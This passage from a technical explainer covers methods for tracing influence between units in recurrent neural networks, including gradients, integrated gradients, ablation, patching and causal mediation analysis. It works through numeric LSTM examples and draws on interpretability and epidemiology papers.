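0.982^4 \int_0^1 4\,\sigma'(4h)\,dh = 0.982^4\,\big(\sigma(4)-\sigma(0)\big) = 0.448
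$$

Lu and colleagues take this method, called integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues (2017). It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, the state chosen to represent the source's absence, to the actual state. Each source's attribution is its average gradient multiplied by its change from the baseline. The attributions of all the sources add up exactly to the difference between the target's values at the actual state and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

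If only one source changes, completeness means that its attribution equals the loss from setting it to the baseline. Running the network twice gives that loss exactly and takes less computation than dozens of gradients. Integrated gradients become worthwhile when there are many sources, because the same backward passes divide the change among all of them.

How integrated gradients divide influence among sources depends on how the sources interact. Suppose an input gate and an update candidate are both at 1, so the unit writes 1 × 1 = 1. If both move from 0 to 1 together, integrated gradients give each an attribution of 0.5. These correctly add up to 1, but setting either source alone to zero would remove the full 1.

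The choice of baseline also affects the result. Lu and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of whether a subject is singular or plural, so they needed a baseline that removed the noun's number but kept its meaning. They used the midpoint between the network's input vectors for the two forms, such as "boy" and "boys", and averaged gradients along the line from there to the actual noun's vector. Their target was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The midpoint usually doesn't match any English word, so the network processes inputs along this line that it never saw in training. Using zero as the baseline for a unit inside the network causes the same problem if that unit's value is rarely near zero.

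### Products that vanish or explode

The size of the Jacobian product is a separate problem at long lags. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by Livi, gives the usual bound, which is that the norm of the product is at most the product of the norms. A Jacobian's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change. If every norm is at most 0.9, no more than about 0.5% of a small change remains after 50 steps. If every norm is 1.1, the bound allows a small change to grow by a factor of up to about 117 over the same 50 steps. The actual product may be much smaller than the bound, because one step may shrink the direction that the previous step stretched.

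In an LSTM, the derivative along the route that stays inside a single cell state cannot exceed 1, because it is a product of forget gates, each of which is at most 1. Derivatives along routes that pass through the recurrent weights can exceed 1 and may grow very large. If a derivative of 117 held across a change of 0.02, the output would move by more than 2, which is impossible for a number between −1 and 1. Such a derivative still shows that the target is highly sensitive, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of a larger change.

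To keep training stable, programmers often clip gradients, meaning they shrink any that exceed a set size. Clipping has to be off during measurement because a clipped gradient no longer equals the derivative.

A vanishing derivative can be accurate, since most signals in a recurrent network do fade. When Livi estimated a time scale for each unit in trained LSTMs, most were close to two steps and a few were much longer. If a unit's influence decays exponentially with a time scale of two steps, less than 1% is left after ten. A typical unit's decay is therefore a poor guide to influence at long lags, where a few slow units may carry nearly all of it. Livi estimated these time scales from the diagonal of the Jacobian product, which covers each unit's effect on itself, and discarded the entries between different units. The time scales therefore indicate which units can hold a signal for a long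 time, but not which other units the signal reaches.

### Averaging over inputs and probe states

Each derivative is computed at one time step in one sentence, so a map of a network needs some kind of average over many of them. A plain average can hide a strong influence because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose a target unit holds a cell state of 2 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones, and a source unit opens the target's forget gate in both cases. With the gate at 0.9 and a weight of 1, the forget-gate term is 0.18 for plural subjects and −0.18 for singular ones. The average over a balanced set of sentences is zero, even though the source helps preserve the target's cell state in every sentence.

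Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. It also makes a source that pushes the target up and down at random look as strong as a consistent one, so it helps to report the signed average too. Another option is to group the inputs by a feature that might reverse the sign, as Lu and colleagues do with separate sets of inputs for singular and plural nouns. When the question is about a gate, the gate itself can be the target. The derivative of a forget gate with respect to a source's output one step earlier is $f(1-f)W^f_{ij}$, which always has the same sign as the weight.

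Averaging the gradient over different states of the network can also reduce saturation. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, did this with a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuit of 36 units is fully known. They used an automated search to write programs that predict the circuit's activity, then checked whether the programs had found the real connections. For each program, they computed the one-step Jacobian at 11 probe states, with all 36 units at 0, then all at 0.1, and so on up to 1, and averaged the results. They set outside inputs to zero so the Jacobian would reflect the circuit's own connections. In the example of units A and B, averaging the slope over the same 11 values gives 0.453, close to the true loss of 0.448.

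The averaged Jacobian revealed a fault that ordinary testing missed. The best program from an unrestricted search predicted activity almost perfectly under familiar visual patterns, with an average error of 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best program from a search given a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths, had an error of 0.00001. But the distance from the true circuit's Jacobian (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 8.33 for the unrestricted program and only 0.26 for the other. The unrestricted program contained false connections within one group of units and largely missed the inputs that drive that group. On a visual pattern that neither search had used, its prediction error rose to 0.140, compared with 0.00027 for the program from the search with the list.

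These probe states suit a comparison between models of the same circuit, but they would be a poor choice for an LSTM. All the units have the same value in each state, so the average leaves out states where one unit is high and another is low, and a gate might behave differently in those. States from real sentences, chosen to cover a range of gate values, would be more informative. To measure effects over many steps, Lueckmann and colleagues switched on one unit at a time and ran the simulation for 256 steps instead of multiplying Jacobians.

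### The Jacobian in newer recurrent models

Several newer recurrent designs have simpler Jacobians because they drop the recurrent weights between units. In selective state-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, each number in memory decays by a factor that depends on the layer's current input but not on the other numbers in that layer's memory. The whole Jacobian from one step's memory to the next is therefore diagonal, like the cell-state block of an LSTM's Jacobian.

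Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, a redesign of the LSTM for large language models, use two kinds of block that differ on this point. The mLSTM block has no recurrent weights between its units. Its memory is a matrix $C_t$, which it updates as

$$
C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + n_t\,v_t k_t^{\top},
$$

where the gates and the vectors $v_t$ and $k_t$ all come from the block's current input. The derivative of any entry with respect to its own value at an earlier step $s$ is $f_t\,f_{t-1}\cdots f_{s+1}$, and its derivative with respect to any other earlier entry is zero. Because the gates do not depend on the memory, the derivative also predicts the effect of large changes to the memory exactly. If someone sets an entry to zero at step $s$, the loss at step $t$ is the old value times that product.

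Units in such a network still influence each other, but only through the layers above. A could still control B's forget gate if A were in a lower layer than B, and the gate would saturate as before. But a signal can return from B to A's layer only if the network generates a word and then reads it as its next input.

The sLSTM block keeps the recurrent weights but divides its units into groups called heads and connects only units in the same head. With four heads of equal size, three quarters of the possible connections are absent. The Jacobian entries for units in different heads are zero at every lag within that block. Pöppel and colleagues clip the part of the gradient that passes through these weights at a magnitude of 10 to stop it exploding over long texts.

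The sLSTM's input gate is an exponential, which never flattens out as $\sigma$ does. That might seem to remove saturation, but the block also divides its cell state by a running total of its gates, called the normalizer. If $N_{t-1}$ is the old normalizer and $r$ is the cell state divided by the normalizer, the update becomes

$$
r_t = (1-p)\,r_{t-1} + p\,g_t, \qquad p = \frac{n_t}{f_t N_{t-1} + n_t}.
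$$

The derivative of $r_t$ with respect to the input gate's total input is $p(1-p)(g_t - r_{t-1})$. The factor $p(1-p)$ has the same form as the slope of $\sigma$, so the influence of a source on this gate still shrinks when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

Recurrent weights slow a network down because each step has to wait for the outputs of the one before. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey of recurrent models, notes that the mLSTM can process a whole sequence in parallel during training and the sLSTM cannot. But Pöppel and colleagues argue that connections between memory cells let a network keep track of a changing state, such as the variables in a piece of code. They describe a mix of seven mLSTM blocks to every sLSTM block. At that ratio, a 48-block model has six sLSTM blocks, where units in the same layer can influence one another from step to step.

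## Measuring influence by ablation and patching

Ablation and patching make a large change in one unit and record the effect, so they can detect a unit that keeps a gate open even when the gate is saturated. In the example with units A and B, silencing A for one step and running the equations again gives the true loss of 0.448 directly.

### Running the network twice

The researcher runs the network twice on the same text. In the first run, the baseline, the researcher stores every unit's output, cell state and gates at every step. The second run is identical up to the chosen step, where the researcher replaces one value in the source unit before any other unit receives it. The network then processes the rest of the text without further intervention. Subtracting the baseline values from those of the second run gives the total effect of the change on every unit at every later step. In a layer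 of 650 units reading a 20-word sentence, one change at the first word gives 24,700 differences, one for each unit's output and cell state at each of the other 19 words.

Both runs need the same input words. If the network is generating its own text, a single different word would change everything after it, and the differences would no longer reflect only influence between units. With the words fixed and any randomness from training switched off, every difference beyond rounding error comes from the replaced value. But almost every unit will differ slightly, because almost all of them are connected to each other. Each difference therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as how much the target unit normally varies or how much it changes when a randomly chosen unit's value is replaced instead.

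Early ablation studies of LSTMs recorded much less than this. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) trained networks of 128 units on four tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, forecasting share prices, forecasting carbon dioxide levels and classifying protein structure. They isolated each unit from its network, fed it a sudden step and a sine wave, and measured how strongly it responded. They then removed units one at a time from the full network to check whether those that responded most strongly mattered most. For digits and carbon dioxide, removing a strongly responding unit generally raised the error more. In the protein network, the average error was about the same whichever unit they removed.

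Hasani and colleagues concluded that the protein network's units contribute about equally. But the remaining units may instead compensate for whichever one is missing, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the final error alone. Each knock-out gave only that one number, though the same run could also have shown how removing the unit affected the other 127.

The measured effect of an ablation on the model's final output depends on which time steps are included. Chien and colleagues ablated their nine controller units and a group of ten "integrator" units, and compared each ablation with removing the same number of random units from the same layer. Over all words, removing the integrators hurt the model's predictions less than removing random units did. At the last word of a sentence, where information from far back is more likely to matter, removing the integrators hurt predictions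 more. The controllers showed the opposite pattern.

### Which value to change, and for how long

The researcher can replace a unit's output, its cell state or one of its gates, for one step or for many. Setting each of them to zero has these effects:

| Value set to zero | For one step | For the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Other units miss the signal once, but the unit keeps its memory | Other units never receive anything from the unit |
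| Output gate | Same as for the output | Same as for the output |
| Cell state | The unit loses everything it has stored, then can write again | Same as for the output |
| Input gate | The unit misses one write | Same as for the output, if its memory starts at zero |
| Forget gate | The unit loses its old memory but keeps what it writes at that step | The unit retains only its latest write |

After changing a cell state, one has to recompute the unit's output from it, or other units will receive a value that doesn't match the new state. When applied over a whole sequence, four of the five ablation choices have the same effect on the rest of the network, because each holds the unit's output at zero. Whole-sequence ablation can therefore show that a unit matters, but not when it stored information or passed it on.

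Ablating a unit at a single time step can show whether it is storing a value or sending it. Suppose a unit stores a value at word 2 and keeps its output gate shut until word 8. Zeroing its output at word 4 has almost no effect, since the output is already near zero. Zeroing its cell state at word 4 removes the signal it would have sent at word 8. Together, these results show that the unit was holding the value at word 4 without sending it. Lakretz and colleagues used ablation to find their two number units, and Taufeeque and colleagues ablated the stored state of their Sokoban network.

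A long memory usually depends on its controller for many steps, so ablating the controller at a single step may not be enough. Ablating A at all five steps keeps B's forget gate at 0.5, so B's cell state ends at $0.5^5 = 0.031$ instead of 0.913, a loss of 0.882. The five single-step losses add up to 5 × 0.448 = 2.24, which is more than B's cell state at any step.

| Steps with A silent | B's final cell state | Total loss | Extra loss from one more silent step |
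|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.913 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.448 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 0.676 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.793 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.852 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.882 | 0.030 |

Each silent step multiplies B's final memory by 0.5/0.982, or about 0.509, so each further step has less memory left to remove. The proportions can be multiplied here, giving $0.913 \times 0.509^5 = 0.031$, only because B writes nothing new and A affects nothing else. In a real network, ablating the whole window is the only reliable way to find its effect.

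### What to put in place of the old value

Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is an extreme setting for a gate and doesn't show what would happen if the gate stopped responding to the text. The gate's average value, or its value on another sentence, is a better replacement for testing that.

Zero can also be an extreme value for an output. Suppose A's output averages 0.8 on ordinary text and rises to 1 in the example. The network can rely on that 0.8 as if it were a constant in B's forget gate. Replacing A's output with 0.8 at one step lowers the gate from 0.982 to 0.961, and B loses only 0.020. Over all five steps B loses 0.094, compared with 0.882 when A's output is set to zero. Setting the output to zero measures what B loses if A sends nothing, while using the average measures what B loses if A's output stays at its usual level.

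Replacing a unit's activation with its average can also mislead. A unit that swings between −0.9 and 0.9, for example, may almost never be at its average of zero, so other units would receive a signal they rarely received in training.

Patching avoids this by using a real value from a second input. To find where a model stores whether a subject is singular or plural, one could run it on "the boys near the car" and "the boy near the car", then copy one unit's cell state at "car" from the singular run into the plural run. The two sentences should line up word for word so that the copied value comes from the same step. If B's later values move towards those of the singular run, the source unit carries information about number that B uses.

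*Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes a version of this for networks that recognize images over several steps. One copy of the network received an image, and the other received the same image with one property changed, such as the object's height in the frame. At a chosen step, the experimenters took the recurrent signal entering one layer of the second copy and fed it to the same layer of the first. As a control, they shuffled the numbers in this signal, which kept its overall size but scrambled its content.

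Patching leaves unchanged whatever the two inputs have in common. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from a small transformer built to carry out a known procedure. One of its connections carries only the position of each word. Zeroing that connection shows that it is necessary, but patching it from another input makes it look unnecessary because the positions are the same in both inputs. Likewise, an LSTM unit that counts words would have the same value in the "boy" and "boys" sentences, so patching it between them would have no effect even if the network needed the count.

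Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It can delete information that later parts of the network need, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a transformer, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. The extra damage from zero and the average must be spoofing, because every constant deletes the same information about the sentence.

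Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. A drawback of the method for tracing influence between units is that the best constant for the final predictions may not be the one that least disrupts a particular target unit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take two matched inputs that differ in the feature of interest. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the source's values on them, and $\Delta$ its value on the other input minus its value on the current one. A replacement value $v$ then gives a dose of

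$$
\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.
$$

A dose of 1 leaves the source unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two inputs, and −1 sets it to its value on the other input, as in ordinary patching. If a unit's output is 0.9 after plural subjects and 0.7 after singular ones, setting it to zero in a plural sentence is a dose of −8, far beyond the −1 that would swap in the singular value. In a singular sentence, setting it to zero is a dose of +8, which exaggerates the singular signal instead of removing it.

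In a test of four transformer language models judging statements true or false, the effects of 68 of 81 later components changed in proportion to the dose between −1 and 1. Beyond a full swap, the response levelled off. LSTM gates saturate, so their responses may well be nonlinear even within that range. Testing three or four doses instead of one would reveal any nonlinearity with little extra computation.

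### One run per candidate

As with forward-mode derivatives, finding everything that influenced one target takes a separate run for each candidate. For a unit at the end of the 20-word sentence, that means 24,700 runs, whereas computing gradients takes one backward pass.

The gap between ablation and gradients is smaller for a complete map. Each of those 24,700 ablation runs also records the effect on every other possible target, so the map needs no further runs. Gradients need one backward pass per target, or about 24,700 in total. Each ablation run can also skip the earlier words by starting from the state stored at the step of the change.

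To save compute, researchers often shortlist candidate units by gradient and ablate only those. Ordinary gradients can miss the units that hold a forget gate near 1, so it is safer to shortlist with integrated gradients or with gradients averaged over several states.

Testing combinations of units requires many more ablations than testing units individually. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports 1,300 ablations for each grammatical task, one for every LSTM unit in the model. Testing every pair would have taken 844,350. The experimenters instead ranked the units by how much each mattered alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten. This is efficient if removing each important unit alone noticeably hurts performance, but it can miss units that compensate for one another.

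### When other units make up for the missing one

Suppose another unit, D, also sends an output of 1 to B's forget gate with a weight of 4. With A and D both active, the gate is at $\sigma(8) = 0.9997$ and B ends the five steps at 0.998. Silencing A throughout lowers the gate to 0.982, and B ends at 0.913, a loss of 0.085. Silencing D instead has the same effect. Silencing both lowers B's final value to 0.031, a loss of 0.967, which is nearly six times the sum of the two individual losses.

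The sum of separate effects can therefore be far larger than the joint effect, as it was for A's five steps, or far smaller, as it is here. A ranking by single ablations might place both A and D below the cut-off, so nobody would test them together.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes to address this by removing a primary set of components, measuring every other component's effect again, and ranking those components by how much their effects have grown. In the example, silencing D reduces B by 0.085 while A is active and by 0.882 once A is silent, so D would rank highly. In GPT-2 small, the method recovered backup components that earlier researchers had documented. However, it needs a good primary set to start from, and neither A nor D stands out at first.

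Researchers who study transformers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect after *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated signal and that removing it only exposes their effect, although both names suggest that the network reacts to damage. Of the 68 components with a proportional response, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. D fits the argument that compensation need not be a reaction, since it sends the same output whether or not A is active. Its effect grows only because the gate has moved to a steeper part of its curve.

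Surviving random ablations doesn't prove that a network is redundant. *Slower is Better* (2021) compares standard 128-unit LSTMs with a modified design that forgets more slowly. When random units were removed five at a time, the modified network lost accuracy more slowly. The paper's explanation is that only a small group of units held the long-term information, so most random removals missed them. Removing the suspected group first made accuracy fall faster.

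A single unit can look useless when its function is instead spread over many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit barely changed the model's predictions. But the same distinction was also spread over many units as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of their values. Removing that direction from all of them harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size.

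### When the signal comes back

Compensation can also take time, so an effect can be large one step after the change and gone a few steps later. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to find a reward on a track by adding up their speed. When they altered the speed input for a single step, the network's estimate of its location went wrong, then returned to the expected value at the next step. They then repeated the test, but reduced the recurrent weights just before the correction to the two strongest patterns that make up the weight matrix. The estimate did not recover, so the correction depended on the many weaker patterns.

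In an LSTM, a difference between the two runs can shrink because other units rebuild the lost value or simply because the forget gate discards it. The update equation separates these cases. If primes mark the ablated run, the difference in unit $i$'s cell state is exactly

$$
c'_{i,t} - c_{i,t} = f'_{i,t}\,(c'_{i,t-1} - c_{i,t-1}) + (f'_{i,t} - f_{i,t})\,c_{i,t-1} + (n'_{i,t}\,g'_{i,t} - n_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}).
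$$

The first term carries the old difference forward, reduced by the forget gate. The other two come from changes in what the unit keeps and writes. Suppose we set a cell state of 2 to zero and the forget gate stays at 0.98 in both runs. After five steps, the first term alone would leave a difference of −1.81. If the measured difference is only −0.2, the unit has written back most of the missing value, using signals that remained in other units or arrived with new words.

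The most detailed recent evidence on recovery comes from looped transformers, which pass the same text through the same layers several times. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, so its loops are a little like time steps. For each word in the vocabulary, they used averaged Jacobians to find the direction in the network's state that most raises that word's score at the end of a loop. If $d$ is such a direction, scaled to length one, they removed it from a state $h$ by

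$$
h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot d)\,d.
$$

They made this change at every word of the prompt, in the middle layers of the chosen loops, and counted how many of 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. In one experiment they removed the direction for the concept the question was about. In another they removed the ten directions at each point that together best reconstructed the state there.

| What Wang and Reid removed | Loop 2 only | Loop 4 only | Loops 2 to 4 |
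|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, for the question's concept | 42 of 42 correct | 32 | 30 |
| Ten directions that best reconstruct the state | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Control: one unrelated word's direction | – | – | 42 |
| Control: ten random words' directions | – | – | 37 |

Ablating ten directions shows that loop 2 contributes to the answers, although ablating only one suggests that it contributes nothing. Wang and Reid warn that single-direction ablation understates what this stage carries. In their account, loop 3 can rebuild one missing direction from what is left, but not ten.

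In a related experiment, Wang and Reid tracked the recovery across loops by swapping one concept for another in loop 2 and recording how highly the network ranked the original and new answers. In the trials where the swap failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Swapping in loop 2 alone changed the final answer in 40 of 192 trials, compared with 73 when the swap was maintained through loops 2, 3 and 4.

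Removing ten directions differed from removing one in more than the number removed. The ten were the most prominent directions in each state, so removing them probably took away much more activity than removing ten random words' directions. They may also have included the answer itself. The experiment still shows that a null result from one narrow ablation is weak evidence that a stage is unimportant.

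Unlike an LSTM, a looped transformer can also recover erased information from the prompt, because it has access to the whole prompt on every loop. Wang and Reid tested the effect of this access in Huginn, a model that feeds the encoded prompt back in at each of its 16 repetitions. When they cut off that input from the eighth repetition, the median rank of the correct answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition. An LSTM receives each word once, so if a unit regains erased information about an earlier word and no later word supplies it, that information must have survived elsewhere in the network's state. To find where, researchers can ablate the source over a longer window, together with the units whose effects grow once the source is ablated.

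## Separating direct from indirect influence when state persists

The total effect of silencing a unit includes any effect that passes through other units it has changed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region of a finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to sudden silencing also disrupting downstream circuits. The immediate breakdown therefore overstates how much singing depends on the region itself.

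Recurrent networks add a further difficulty because the source, a third unit or the target itself may store a signal before its effect appears.

### Three units with memory

Take three units with no gates and simple linear updates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M_t &= 0.9\,M_{t-1} + 0.2\,G_{t-1} + 0.3\,R_{t-1}\\
G_t &= 0.8\,G_{t-1}\\
R_t &= 0.7\,R_{t-1} + 0.5\,G_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

We want to explain the value of a memory, M. G writes to M directly and also writes to R, which writes to M. Suppose we raise G by 1 at a single step and let the units run. We then repeat the run with R frozen, meaning we hold R at the values it has when G is not raised.

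| Lag | Change in G | Change in R | Change in M | Change in M with R frozen | Share relayed by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.845 | 0.794 | 0.434 | 45% |

At a lag of one step, R has only just received the signal, so none of the change in M comes through it. The share passing through R grows to 54% at lag 4 and levels off at about 79%, even though the weights stay the same. Whether G acts on M mostly directly or mostly through R therefore depends on the lag.

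### What to freeze, and when

The 0.34 at lag 2 combines two paths from G to M, so it does not measure G's direct effect alone. On the first path, G keeps 0.8 of the pulse for one step and then writes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to M. On the second, M receives 0.2 immediately and keeps 0.9 of it, which adds 0.18. The signal is stored in G on the first path and in M on the second, and a researcher looking for the unit that stores some piece of information needs to tell these apart.

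We can separate them by freezing more units. If we return G to its baseline value straight after the pulse, with R still frozen, only the 0.18 remains. If we instead freeze M at that step, only the 0.16 remains. Freezing all three units at the intermediate step leaves nothing, because no arrow within a layer skips a step. Strictly, then, direct influence within a layer exists only at a lag of one. At any longer lag, a "direct effect" means little unless the researcher lists which units they froze and at which steps.

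The choice of which steps to freeze matters as much as the choice of units. At lag 3, freezing R only at step 1 lowers the change in M from 0.794 to 0.554, a loss of 0.240. Freezing R only at step 2 lowers it to 0.569, a loss of 0.225. These losses add up to 0.465, but freezing R at both steps removes only 0.360. The sum is 0.105 higher because it double-counts the part of the signal that stays in R from step 1 to step 2, which either single-step freeze removes.

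In an LSTM, freezing R means restoring its cell state as well as its output. Otherwise the change in its cell state can reach M once the freeze ends.

### When two signals meet in a gate

In the linear example, the relayed and unrelayed parts always add up to the total, but with gates they need not. Suppose M now has a cell state of 1, writes nothing new, and has the forget gate $\sigma(2g+2r)$, where $g$ and $r$ are the outputs of G and R at the previous step. When G switches on, its own memory keeps it on, and R copies G's output one step later. By the time M's gate receives both signals, they are either both 1 or both 0.

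The gate is at 0.982 when G and R are both on and at 0.5 when both are off, so the total effect of G is 0.482. To find the direct effect, we hold R fixed and change only G.

| | R held off | R held on |
|---|---|---|
| Gate with G off | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Gate with G on | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Direct effect of G | 0.381 | 0.101 |

G's direct effect is nearly four times as large with R off as with R on, because R alone opens the gate most of the way. Each number is correct for its own setting of R, and no further measurement could show that one of them is the real direct effect.

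### Controlled, natural and path-specific effects

Epidemiologists faced the same problem when they asked how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. For example, they asked how much of the reduction in heart attacks from quitting smoking comes through a route other than blood pressure. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland formalized this question in 1992 as the "pure direct effect". Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), adopted their definition under the name "natural direct effect" and contrasted it with a controlled direct effect.

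A controlled direct effect holds the mediator at a value the researcher chooses. Both numbers in the gate example, 0.381 and 0.101, are controlled direct effects. A natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would have had if the source had not changed. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin held at a normal dose is positive.

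Suppose that in an LSTM, unit G sets the update candidate and unit R opens the input gate. Raising G while holding R at its old value, which keeps the gate closed, writes nothing to memory, even if raising G normally causes R to open the gate.

The natural indirect effect is the change in the target when the source instead keeps its old value and the mediator takes the value it would have had if the source had changed. Pearl points out that this effect has no controlled version, because holding other variables fixed cannot block the direct arrow from source to target.

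Let $Y(g,r)$ be the value of M's gate and $R(g)$ the value that R takes when G is at $g$. For switching G on, the natural effects are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct:}\quad & Y(1,R(0)) - Y(0,R(0)) = 0.881 - 0.500 = 0.381\\
\text{indirect:}\quad & Y(0,R(1)) - Y(0,R(0)) = 0.881 - 0.500 = 0.381
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.762, more than the total effect of 0.482. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is switching G off, and its indirect effect is $Y(1,R(0)) - Y(1,R(1)) = -0.101$. Subtracting this from the direct effect gives the total, 0.381 + 0.101 = 0.482. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of each effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

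The direction of the change also affects experiments on networks. Silencing G in a sentence where it was on leaves R on, and the measured direct effect is 0.101. The effect is 0.381 if a researcher instead patches an active G into a sentence where it was off, which leaves R off. Two researchers could therefore correctly measure the same connection and get strengths that differ by a factor of nearly four.

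Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, describe how to divide a total effect among paths so that the shares always sum to the total. Starting with every path off, one switches on each path in turn and records how much the outcome changes. A path's share can depend on which paths are already on. In the gate example, the path switched on first gets 0.381 and the other gets 0.101. The difference of 0.280 comes from the interaction between the two signals, which reduces the share of whichever path is switched on second. Daniel and colleagues call the choice of order somewhat arbitrary in many contexts.

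The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of mediators. With two mediators, where the earlier one can affect the later one, there are four paths and 4! = 24 ways to split the total effect. With $n$ ordered mediators, there are $2^n$ paths and $(2^n)!$ ways to split it, so three mediators give 40,320. Averaging over all orders avoids having to choose one, and gives each path 0.241 in the gate example. Integrated gradients give the same answer here because the two signals enter the gate symmetrically.

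Pearl also defined a path-specific effect for any chosen set of paths. It is the change in the outcome when every variable receives changed values along the chosen arrows and baseline values along all the others. This switches off individual arrows instead of holding whole variables fixed. He noted that some of these effects cannot be estimated from data even when there are no hidden causes, and left open which ones.

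### Why a stored signal needs two values at once

Persistent state produces effects that are hard to estimate. In the linear example, suppose we want only the part of the lag-3 effect that goes from G to R, then to M at the next step, and then stays in M. This part equals 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135. To isolate it, we have to use two values of R at the same step, passing the changed value to M and updating R's own memory from the unchanged one. Otherwise some of the signal would stay in R and reach M a step later.

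Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005) that this conflict makes a path-specific effect impossible to estimate, even from experiments. In one of their examples, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics used to treat it. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia would then have to be at its AZT level when it affects survival directly and at its no-AZT level when it determines the antibiotics, but no patient can be in both states.

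In general, the conflict arises when the treatment reaches a variable that has both included and excluded paths to the outcome. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that if there are no recanting witnesses or hidden variables, the effect can be estimated under standard assumptions. In a recurrent network, any unit that both stores a signal and passes it on can be a recanting witness, so the conflict is common.

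*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes how much this limits estimation in practice. With one mediator and one earlier variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, there are four paths. Switching them off one at a time takes the outcome through five stages, from all paths on to all paths off. The middle stage needs the earlier variable at two values at once, so it cannot be estimated without stronger assumptions. The same is true of the effects of the two paths switched off just before and just after that stage.

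One way to avoid the conflict is to group paths by the variable the treatment changes first. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) does this for a single treatment and repeatedly measured mediators. An effect counts as mediated only if the treatment itself changes the mediator. If the treatment changes some other variable, which then changes the mediator, the effect counts as direct. If we apply this rule to the linear example and treat G's later values as the other variable, the effect mediated by R at lag 3 is 0.240, compared with 0.360 if we count every path through R. The remaining 0.120 stays in G for a step before reaching R, so the rule counts it as direct.

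Repeated treatments cause a similar problem. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) studies how sustained smoking affects blood pressure through body weight measured at several visits. It excludes any path from one treatment that passes through a later one. The same rule makes sense for ablation over a window. If we silence G at two consecutive steps, the first ablation can't have an effect through G at the second step, because the second ablation overwrites G's value there.

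Clinical researchers also have incomplete records. *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators* (Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues, 2019) had to allow for patients in a cardiovascular trial who died before anyone could measure the mediator. Pearl notes that measuring natural effects directly would mean testing the same patients twice, with and without treatment.

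None of this applies to a network, which a researcher can rerun at will. The researcher can also easily give R two values, using R's output from the changed run to compute M's update, and R's output and cell state from the baseline run to compute R's own update. This takes custom code, since an ordinary LSTM sends the same output to every unit. But it needs no statistical assumptions, and it works for any combination of paths, including the middle stage that researchers cannot estimate in people.

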